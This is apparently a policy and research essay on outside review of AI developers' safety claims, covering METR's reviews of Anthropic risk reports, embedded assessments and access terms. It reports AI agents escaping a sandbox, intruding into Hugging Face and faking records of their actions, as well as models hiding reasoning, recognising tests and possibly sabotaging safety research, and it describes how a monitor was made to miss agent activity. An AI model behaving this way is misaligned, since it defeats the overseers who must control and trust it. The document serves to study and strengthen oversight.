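AAL-2 calls for an accredited lead auditor who can bring in specialists and follows stricter rules on independence, such as not relying too heavily on one client. A large audit firm might meet the organisational requirements more easily than a small nonprofit, but it would have to hire or subcontract people who understand alignment. METR's four-company assessment had some features of AAL-2, including access to internal evidence, though its window was one month rather than several.

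At AAL-3, several accredited auditors would work with the developer for years, paid by someone other than the developer, and an oversight body would read their unredacted reports. No single nonprofit, institute or firm seems able to provide that. Embedded assessment is a step toward AAL-3. AAL-4 borrows from arms-control inspections, and the paper's authors expect that governments would have to be involved. In January, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

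A higher level mainly adds protection against a careless or dishonest company, and adds less against the honest mistakes that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Even at AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues allow for unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques. Auditors with full access to a company could still approve a flawed theory if they all believed it.

### Matching the reviewer to the check

University scientists are the obvious people to question a theory like that. There are far more of them than there are professional evaluators, and most work outside the alignment field. They can criticise a company in public without losing a contract, and other scientists can criticise them in turn. They can also find problems without special access. The Star mentions a group in Italy that used poetry to get bomb-related instructions out of a model.

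Independent scientists are well suited to checking single studies that developers have published. For example, a university team could use the public code from the study by Chen and colleagues to look for mistakes, or try the methods on a test that the agents never saw, without asking Anthropic for anything.

The drawbacks of relying on academics are mostly practical. Journal review usually takes months, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. Most academics have no security clearance, and an agreement that lets them see a company's secrets may also stop them publishing what they find. Export controls can bar foreign nationals from some information, which complicates work in international research groups. Few universities could afford to repeat an experiment on a model the size of a commercial one, even if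 a developer gave them the model.

An evaluator that already has access could hire academics as subcontractors. This would bring in people with different assumptions, but it would give up much of the open criticism that makes academics useful.

The safety institutes and nonprofits with access to the developer's models are better suited to checking methods in use. They can test a new model before its release, and the institutes can handle dangerous material, such as information about biological weapons, that a university might not want its students to work with.

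METR has the strongest record on overall safety assessments, though it could use help from specialists in combining evidence. Anyone can criticise an assessment once the developer publishes it, but only reviewers with access to the developer's internal evidence can compare the assessment with what was left out.

The research process is the hardest thing for an outsider to check, because most of the evidence is in internal logs and the memories of staff. Audit firms have relevant experience, since financial auditors routinely read confidential records, test whether a company follows its own procedures and distinguish error from fraud. They have also failed badly, as at Enron, and Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who depend on a few large clients are prone to such failures. A firm could also confirm that a developer had logged every experiment without knowing whether the experiments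 were any good.

A developer can limit what any of these reviewers check by refusing to show them something. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company has no good reason for refusing, as financial auditors do. A regulator such as the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, can go further. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents and evaluate models itself. It could, in principle, require a developer to hand over the failed attempts behind a safety claim, then have independent experts go through them.

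A regulator's powers are useful for this checking only if the rules cover alignment. Brundage and colleagues compared how far different rules cover unintended behaviour by AI systems, a category that includes misalignment. They rated the EU's Code of Practice as covering this category fully, and the California and New York laws only in part.

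## Does outside review find errors that internal review missed?

Outside reviewers have caught mistakes that a developer's own staff missed, but there are few clear cases, and we can't tell from them what share of all the mistakes the reviewers caught. Most of the evidence comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. These reviews cover overall safety assessments rather than individual AI-written studies, so they are only indirect evidence about AI-generated safety research. They are still useful because METR published its objections point by point and Anthropic's own staff had reviewed some of the same documents.

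### October 2025: an answer that Anthropic had to correct

METR's first review covered Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic described nine ways a model acting on its own could contribute to a later catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research and poisoning the training data of future models. It argued that each added little risk, partly because the models were unreliable on complex tasks and could not reliably hide their reasoning while doing them. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the report in parallel, and METR read a draft of that review.

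Early on, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that the argument seemed to depend on and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. Several concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If training penalizes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, and a clean chain of thought is then much weaker evidence that it has none. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

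This is the clearest case of an outsider's work exposing a factual mistake that insiders had not caught. METR made Anthropic commit in writing to specific facts and then asked for the support behind one of them. This required no special technique, and an employee could have asked the same question, since the evidence was already inside the company. The case doesn't show that only an outsider could have found the mistake, because the two reviews overlapped and the internal team might have found it with more time.

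METR's other objections were more about reasoning than facts. It thought a model could pursue bad goals without ever writing about them, which weakened Anthropic's argument that monitoring would have revealed such goals. It also thought Anthropic had underrated evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which can make the model behave better in tests than elsewhere.

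METR raised two further objections about safety research done by AI. It said that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research, and pointed out that current systems could conceivably sabotage such research if a company took no precautions. METR also thought Anthropic had focused on whether a model could spoil particular experiments and paid too little attention to whether it could steer a team towards the wrong ones.

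An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were removed as Anthropic revised its report. But the review doesn't separate issues that Anthropic's internal team had also raised from those that only METR noticed, so we can't tell from these counts how many errors the internal team missed. None of the issues changed the conclusion that the risk was low.

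### March 2026: misbehaviour that the tests did not catch

The next sabotage risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which came out two months later, describes the materials the reviewers had in March: an unredacted copy of the report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR's main disagreement in March was about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, meaning how likely its tests were to detect bad behaviour if the model had any. One reason for doubt was evaluation awareness. The other was that the assessment had missed some minor misaligned behaviours the reviewers knew about, so they inferred that similar ones might remain undetected.

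Those misses are evidence that Anthropic's internal testing was incomplete. They are weaker evidence that outside review finds errors internal review missed, because METR did not claim in its summary that its reviewers had discovered the behaviours. The outside reviewers may have contributed by treating the misses as important evidence of how good the tests were.

Anthropic revised the report during the process, and METR published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions. METR recommended that readers use the first review. A review of the corrected text alone would have hidden any errors the reviewers had caught.

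METR again agreed with the overall conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Nobody has that evidence when deciding whether to release a model, so a review that relies on it gives less support to the original decision than its verdict suggests.

### May 2026: the survey of sixteen people

The May review is the least favourable of the three. It dealt with part of a separate document, Anthropic's general risk report of February 2026. In that section, the company argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer show its limits. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

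The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met this threshold, but five had first given answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted those five and said they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

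Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly said the model fell short. The company thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR considered the published sentence inaccurate. By its count, 15 people had put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one had not directly answered.

The sentence was still in the report when METR reviewed it, even though Anthropic's staff had already reviewed the report internally. Someone at Anthropic knew about the missing answer, because the company told METR about it, but the insiders had decided it was harmless. METR, which had no stake in that decision, disagreed.

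Correcting the count would change little by itself. The survey's design was a much bigger problem. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 participants had thought there was a 45% chance that the model could do the job, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. The results would have been the same if everyone had put the chance at zero.

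METR found other features of the survey that could have pushed the answers down. The survey's title named the safety level it would help to rule in or out. The key question was in a table labeled, roughly, as capabilities Anthropic did not expect to see in the next three months. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and people may find it harder to defend an alarming answer in conversation than to tick a box. METR had seen only summaries of these conversations, though it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. It also doubted that staff could judge the question well, because its own earlier experiments had shown that developers estimate the effect of AI on their work poorly.

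METR concluded that Anthropic had not supported its claim with adequate evidence. Using only the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed with the claim. But it agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because months of public use had produced no credible account of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to describe the software improvements as "modest", a word the survey had included but the report had left out. These corrections are small compared with the criticisms, because a survey answer of "below 50%" would still not support the claim "very unlikely". For future surveys, METR recommended an option such as "below 1%", neutral wording and more participants. It also suggested that Anthropic report measures that might give earlier warning, such as the efficiency of its algorithms over time.

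### November 2026: was progress twice as fast?

Benzinga (2026) reports that in its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic said it was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements.

METR reviewed this report in two parts. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) described a fairly light review that relied only on the internal version of the report. Relying on the text alone limits what a reviewer can find, since the wrong answer about training pressure in 2025 came to light only when METR asked for something that was not in the text. Anthropic's comments also led METR to improve its methods and clarify some wording.

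METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was more ambitious. METR made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing instead of criticising the company's argument. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, including scores for unreleased models.

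The main calculation used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. METR divided the rate at which the score of Anthropic's models has risen since October 2025 by the rate before then. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the result as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

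A ratio like this depends heavily on the earlier period. Suppose the index rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier period was unusually slow and 13 points a year was closer to normal, the ratio is only about 1.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR raised the possibility that the earlier period was unusually slow, and warned that the index could exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify.

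Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. These explanations have different implications, and the public data can't settle which is right. METR's overall judgement was "around twice" the earlier rate, and it said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

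METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's staff made much larger claims about their own productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. It had been just as sceptical in May of a staff survey that pointed towards low risk, which is some reassurance that it was not favouring alarming evidence.

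### Error, or only later data?

METR's figure is higher than the one Anthropic published in August, but some of the difference comes from timing. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another between August and September, and a third between September and October. Its August report came out during this period. thezvi notes that the unreleased model discussed in that report scored only 1.5 points above the earlier Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index, about a month of progress. In the system card for its later Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it included newer models. Anthropic's internal review could not have missed evidence from models that had not finished training.

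The two claims also measure different things. Anthropic compared its research with what it would be without AI, while METR compared progress now with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the rate from 1 to 1.8, which is less than a doubling. A comparison with no AI would give a somewhat higher number, because researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period. The uncertainty in METR's estimate is far larger than any of these differences.

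Timing and definitions don't explain everything, though. Anthropic also wrote a private version of the August report, which METR read. The commentary *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the company had passed 2 overall. METR's own calculation with the private figures put one of the company's indicators at 1.97.

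The company's own indicator, at 1.97, was below 2, but a reader of the public sentence would not have guessed that it was so close, or that staff thought they might have passed 2. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's staff already knew the number and had these doubts, and the public statement was more definite than either justified. METR therefore found a gap between what insiders knew and what they published, rather than an error they had overlooked. A reviewer who had read only the public version could not have seen that gap.

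The wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to how much AI speeds up research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the larger assessment, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that thezvi quotes, saying the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to her to have been crossed already.

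Outsiders can't check METR's answer either, because Anthropic redacted parts of the report, which was about 100 pages long in full. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this but defended the redactions. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

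Agreement between METR and a co-founder lends some support, since the finding was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace. The support would be stronger if a second team had reached the same number from the same data. METR's reviewers said their understanding of what might hold progress back changed several times as Anthropic gave them more detail, so a different selection of evidence could have led them to a different view.

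### What counts is the errors that insiders missed

These cases show that outside review can change a document, but not how often it catches errors, because nobody knows how many errors the documents contained. The useful measure is an outside reviewer's detection rate on errors that internal review missed, meaning the share of those errors the reviewer finds.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's agents produce 100 flawed results and its own reviewers catch 60. If an outside reviewer finds half of the remaining 40, 20 go undetected. If the outside reviewer finds only a fifth, 32 go undetected.

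An outsider's overall detection rate can be misleading here. Imagine two reviewers who each check all 100 results without knowing what the insiders found.

| | Flaws found that insiders had caught (out of 60) | Flaws found that insiders had missed (out of 40) | Total found | Flawed results that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 52 | 8 | 60 | 32 |
| Reviewer B | 25 | 20 | 45 | 20 |

Reviewer A finds more flaws than Reviewer B, so A would score higher on a test that counted every flaw equally. But B is far more useful to a developer that has already done its own review, because the developer already knows about most of the flaws A finds.

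Reviewer A could be an evaluator who thinks much like the developer's staff or uses an AI reviewer similar to theirs. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, so a developer that chose outside reviewers by their scores on a general test could easily end up with A. Reviewer B might be the statistician from outside the field, who misses some ordinary bugs but asks whether a test measures what its name suggests.

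METR's reviews fit the table only loosely. The correction about training pressure belongs with the flaws that insiders had missed. The missing survey answer is harder to place, because someone at Anthropic knew about it. The objections about evaluation awareness may not belong in the table, because Anthropic's researchers knew about the problem but considered it less important than METR did, and no later event has shown who was right.

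### How to measure it

Measuring a detection rate requires knowing how many errors there were to find, so some medical journals have planted errors themselves. Editors at the BMJ inserted errors into manuscripts, sent the manuscripts to reviewers and counted how many errors each reviewer caught. The typical reviewer missed most of them. These reviewers saw only the text, much like anyone who reviews a risk report without access to the company. This is a low baseline, but it comes from medicine and from reviewers who had no chance to ask questions or rerun anything.

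The same method would work for AI-generated safety research. The organisers would collect agents' studies, each with its code, logs and write-up, and plant a known flaw in most of them, crisp in some and fuzzy in others. The developer's staff would review the studies by their usual procedure. Outsiders would then review the same studies with the same materials and time. Neither group would know which studies contained a flaw or what the other group had found.

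The test would also need a second internal team. Any new reviewer is likely to catch something that the first reviewers missed, and METR's reviews can't separate that effect from the effect of being an outsider. If a second internal team caught as many of the missed flaws as the outsiders did, the developer could get the same benefit by reviewing its work twice internally. That result wouldn't weaken the case for outside review as a check on what the company tells the public, which is what METR's November work became.

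The organisers would need to leave some studies unaltered so that the test also counts false alarms, because a reviewer who calls every study flawed will have a perfect detection rate and be useless. To a developer deciding whether to listen to outsiders, a reviewer who finds a fifth of the missed flaws and is nearly always right may be more useful than one who finds half of them but also raises hundreds of wrong objections.

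The number of planted flaws matters too. If insiders miss only ten, a reviewer with a true detection rate of 50% will usually find between two and eight of them, and one with a true rate of 20% will usually find four or fewer. A reviewer who finds three could therefore be either kind. With 40 missed flaws, the better reviewer will find between 14 and 26 about 95% of the time, while the weaker one will rarely find more than 13. If insiders catch 60%, as in the example, the organisers need to plant about 100 flaws for insiders to miss 40. Reviewing that many studies properly would take a lot of expert time, and splitting the results by type of flaw would take even more.

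The hardest part of planting flaws in a study is making them realistic. METR raised a version of this problem in 2025, after Anthropic trained models to have hidden faults and reported that its auditors could find them. METR was not surprised, because the faults were broad, common and easy to trigger, and it thought the result revealed little about subtler ones. Bowkis and colleagues worry about mistakes that a whole field fails to think of, which organisers cannot plant on purpose because they would have to think of them first.

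Existing examples of misbehaviour may not suit a test either. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors on METR's own collection of misbehaving AI agents, but dropped the idea because the behaviours did not match what the monitors were meant to catch.

Real mistakes would make better test material. METR recommended that Anthropic test its monitors against incidents that people had already identified, and the same approach could work for reviewers. When an error was found in a study that had passed internal review, the developer would save the uncorrected version. New reviewers could later check it alongside sound studies without being told which were which. The collection would still leave out errors that nobody has found, and it would depend on the developer's willingness to give outsiders a list of its mistakes.

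## What must outside reviewers see, and on what terms are they let in?

METR found Anthropic's mistake about training pressure by asking for evidence that wasn't in the risk report. A reviewer who has only the finished document can check whether the conclusion follows from the reported results, but needs material that developers rarely publish to find out whether those results are complete and properly measured. The public evidence behind Anthropic's 2025 risk report, as METR (2025) lists it, was mostly test scores, audit findings, trials on models deliberately trained to have faults, and observations of models in use. None of it shows how people or agents arrived at those results.

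### What a finished paper leaves out

If a developer's agents report that a new training method makes a model less deceptive, a reviewer would first want the code, to check whether the agents ran the experiment that the write-up describes and whether benchmark answers leaked into the training data. The reviewer would also want the prompts given to the agents, because an agent told to show that the method works, rather than to find out whether it does, may stop testing at the first good result. The reviewer also needs the exact files and text that the tested model saw, to check whether anything in them could have let the model recognise the test.

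Failed and discarded runs expose selective reporting. Suppose a method does nothing, but one run in 20 looks like a success by chance. If the agents try 150 versions, about as many as they tried per failure in the study by Chen and colleagues, they should expect seven or eight apparent successes. The chance of getting none is about one in 2,000. A paper that reports only the best version looks just like a paper about a method that works, unless the reader knows about the other 149.

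Transcripts record the commands an agent ran at each step, the output it got and often its written reasoning. They can show that an agent changed its definition of success halfway through, or knew about a problem that it left out of the write-up. But transcripts can be incomplete or faked. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that the investigators estimated about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. The agents had also learned to fake records of their actions, which affected roughly 7% of the transcripts reviewed. A reviewer therefore needs some record that the agents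 can't edit, such as logs from the machines they ran on.

Checkpoints, the versions of a model saved at different points in training, can expose a method that hides bad behaviour instead of removing it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research showing that scheming-related behaviour can increase during training and then become hidden, because the model stops writing it down or learns to phrase it innocently. They also report that OpenAI's o3 model mentioned that it might be in a test more often as one stage of training progressed, rising from 2% of the time to more than 20%. If the developer compared only the first and last versions of such a model, a lower deception score might just mean that the model had become better at recognising tests.

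Training data and configuration records show what the training rewarded. Anthropic has reported that, in 8% of training episodes, a technical error made rewards depend partly on the model's scratchpad, where it writes its reasoning. METR asked about this kind of training pressure in 2025. If an agent later ran a study that read the model's reasoning for signs of deception, the study's conclusion could be wrong even if its code and data were flawless.

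The people who steered the work know why they chose the question and what they dropped before any agent started. Logs do not show experiments that nobody thought of running. Employees may censor themselves when an outsider interviews them, so a reviewer will want to compare what they say with the records.

### How much access is "appropriate"?

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to define it in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They separate access to the model, information about it, and time to work on it, then propose three levels of access.

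- **Access Level 1** gives evaluators black-box access and minimal information. They can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning, but can't look inside it. This might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- **Access Level 2** adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and substantial information about the model. It might suit a release with a significant jump in capabilities.
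- **Access Level 3** gives white-box access, which means seeing the model's internal activity in full and being able to retrain it, along with comprehensive information. It might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation.

They match these levels to the phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes in the Code. Information useful to reviewers includes training data, internal evaluation results and details of safeguards. Reviewers' access before release ranges from none to more than 20 business days. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

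The levels are meant for tests of whether a model can do something dangerous, so they mainly describe how much of the model an outsider can see. A reviewer of AI-generated research mostly needs to see the experiment. For many studies, a reviewer with black-box access and a record of every run would be better placed than one with the model's weights and only the published paper. Research on a model's internals requires more access to the model. For example, if agents claim to have found a pattern of internal activity that shows when a model is lying, reviewers need at least grey-box access to check it.

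Some of the paper's recommendations also apply to research. For example, lasting access to the same version of a model lets outsiders repeat an evaluation, which makes it harder for a developer to show only its best runs.

### Seven questions about working inside the company

Embedded assessments can give reviewers access to the experiment as well as the model. METR piloted one at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past the company's monitoring of its own agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues, most of them at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, set out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator have to settle.

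The paper recommends that evaluators start by examining the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on those agents, and the alignment of the models. A footnote excludes the use of models to design research experiments, so even this detailed plan for embedded assessments isn't a plan for reviewing AI-generated research, although parts come close. It suggests that evaluators stress-test new alignment techniques before the developer relies on them, using tools comparable to those of the developer's own researchers. They could also ask staff whether current techniques will still work in three, six and twelve months.

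Evaluators can gather information by testing systems directly, questioning staff or reading documents, and according to the paper, most assessments will probably need all three. Direct testing can reveal things that documents don't mention. In its pilot, METR found that changing one setting made Anthropic's system mislabel an agent's activity, so the monitors could miss it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

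An outside assessment can run for a fixed period, until the evaluators have answered their questions, or continuously. If it isn't continuous, it can take place once, on a schedule, after an incident or without warning. A fixed period is easier to plan but can be too short. The Hugging Face investigators planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, partly because they had to clarify how OpenAI had assembled the data and ask for more complete transcripts.

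The paper recommends continuous assessment because internal systems change quickly. The reason is even stronger for AI-generated research. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues could finish a search in 48 hours, so an evaluator who visits once a quarter will mostly see what staff decided to keep. An evaluator who is always there could list experiments as agents start them and later compare the list with what the developer reports. Surprise visits would be less effective, but they would make it harder to tidy up the records beforehand.

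The paper recommends that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar work, and that the developer explain to them any refusal of access. It also calls for a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive details, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body.

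The paper also discusses an exit clause that would let a developer block publication after seeing the findings. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but in research it would recreate the selective reporting that the reviewer was supposed to catch, because the public would see the favourable reviews and few of the others.

### The terms developers have agreed to

| Arrangement | Scope | Duration | Staff contact | Publication | Redaction |
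|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI) | Agents causing harm inside the company | One-month window; also drew on the three-week pilot at Anthropic | Questionnaire and some interviews | No company approval needed | Companies approved use of non-public evidence; report doesn't mark every omission |
| Anthropic, tier 1 (SecureBio) | One narrow topic | Unclear | Unclear | Anthropic must approve | Part of approval |
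| Anthropic, tier 2 | Broader information | Unclear | Unclear | No approval needed | Evaluator may challenge redactions publicly |
| Anthropic, tier 3 (METR) | Risks, incidents and company practices | Ongoing | Staff may talk to METR much as they would to a colleague | Anthropic has no veto | Narrow categories set in advance; METR may challenge them publicly |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Four months | Approved staff | Two reports | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
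| OpenAI and METR | Alignment in one large training run; a monitoring test | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Unclear | Approved researchers | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Model internals during training | Unclear | Works alongside OpenAI's researchers | Mainly for OpenAI; some findings public | Unclear |

Anthropic's top tier is the most generous of these. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees may share with them anything they would share with a colleague working on alignment risk, except customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can require redactions in a few agreed categories,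 but METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

METR is so far the only evaluator in that tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says Anthropic would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review.

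These terms came out of a negotiation. Reuters had reported earlier the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, because they feared that findings could leak trade secrets. Someone familiar with the talks then said Anthropic had become more open. A second source said the dispute was hard to resolve because information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property may also be what a reviewer needs to judge the risk.

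OpenAI had offered tighter terms in the summer. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a review from 21 July to 11 August to which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but escorted them on site and supplied devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they said they expected more transparency in future.

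On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. The agreement with Apollo is the best documented, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes its terms in his blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people will work inside OpenAI and test four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, Apollo will get selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, evaluation results and records of interventions in training.

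METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model is trained by rewarding good results. METR sets its own priorities and samples checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations from the later stages of training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI, which seems right because OpenAI's staff are the main audience.

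### Why developers hold back, and what critics want

Developers have good reasons not to let outsiders see and publish everything. Some safety information could help malicious users. A reviewer who works with several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Even the probabilities that a model gives for its next words can help someone work out its size and architecture, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues.

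Inviting reviewers in can also create legal trouble. After a data breach at Capital One, a US court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report. A developer might reasonably worry that a candid review would end up as evidence against it, while a competitor that refused review would have no such document. OpenAI has particular reason to worry, because California sued it in the same week that ITPro reported on the new agreements.

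Charnock, Williams and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by giving evaluators company devices, logging their activity and restricting what leaves the building. Evaluators could also agree to wait before taking a job with a competitor. Under strong restrictions like these, an embedded evaluator might in some ways be less likely to leak secrets than an employee, who may be able to move straight to a rival.

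Critics of OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators focus on how much access the evaluators get once they are let in. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo speaks to, and can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has already approved. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these details come largely from the announcements of the agreements.

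In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could easily discourage employees from reporting that a result was misleading.

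OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but thinks they fall short of what Altman promised. He notes that OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement signed in September, without mentioning Altman's earlier pledge.

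The AI Evaluator Forum, which supports embedded assessments, has proposed minimum conditions. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, these require evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties to the developer or payments that depend on the outcome. Anthropic's lowest tier doesn't meet the first condition, because Anthropic decides whether the evaluator may publish, but its top tier comes much closer.

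METR asked for more in October. It wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It also said that evaluators running their own experiments on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. Of these requests, that access would matter most to someone checking AI-generated research.

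### Terms that would let a reviewer check the research

Testing how a model behaves requires the model, computing power and time, and a reviewer can do much of it without talking to anyone. Reviewing research depends much more on who chooses the material. Suppose a developer's agents have produced 400 studies, and 10% contain a serious error that the reviewer would recognise. A random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one flawed study. If the developer picks the 30, the reviewer might see none, because staff will naturally choose the studies they're proudest of, even if nobody means to hide anything.

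METR's agreement with OpenAI handles this fairly well, since METR chooses what to sample. But OpenAI chose the training run, and the material comes from training a model rather than from agents' research experiments. Transluce's task is closer to checking research because it concerns the quality of OpenAI's evaluations, some of which agents may well have designed or run. Its weakness is that OpenAI approves the documents in advance. Apollo's access to records of training interventions is also useful, because the records could show that a good result came from an undisclosed change to the training.

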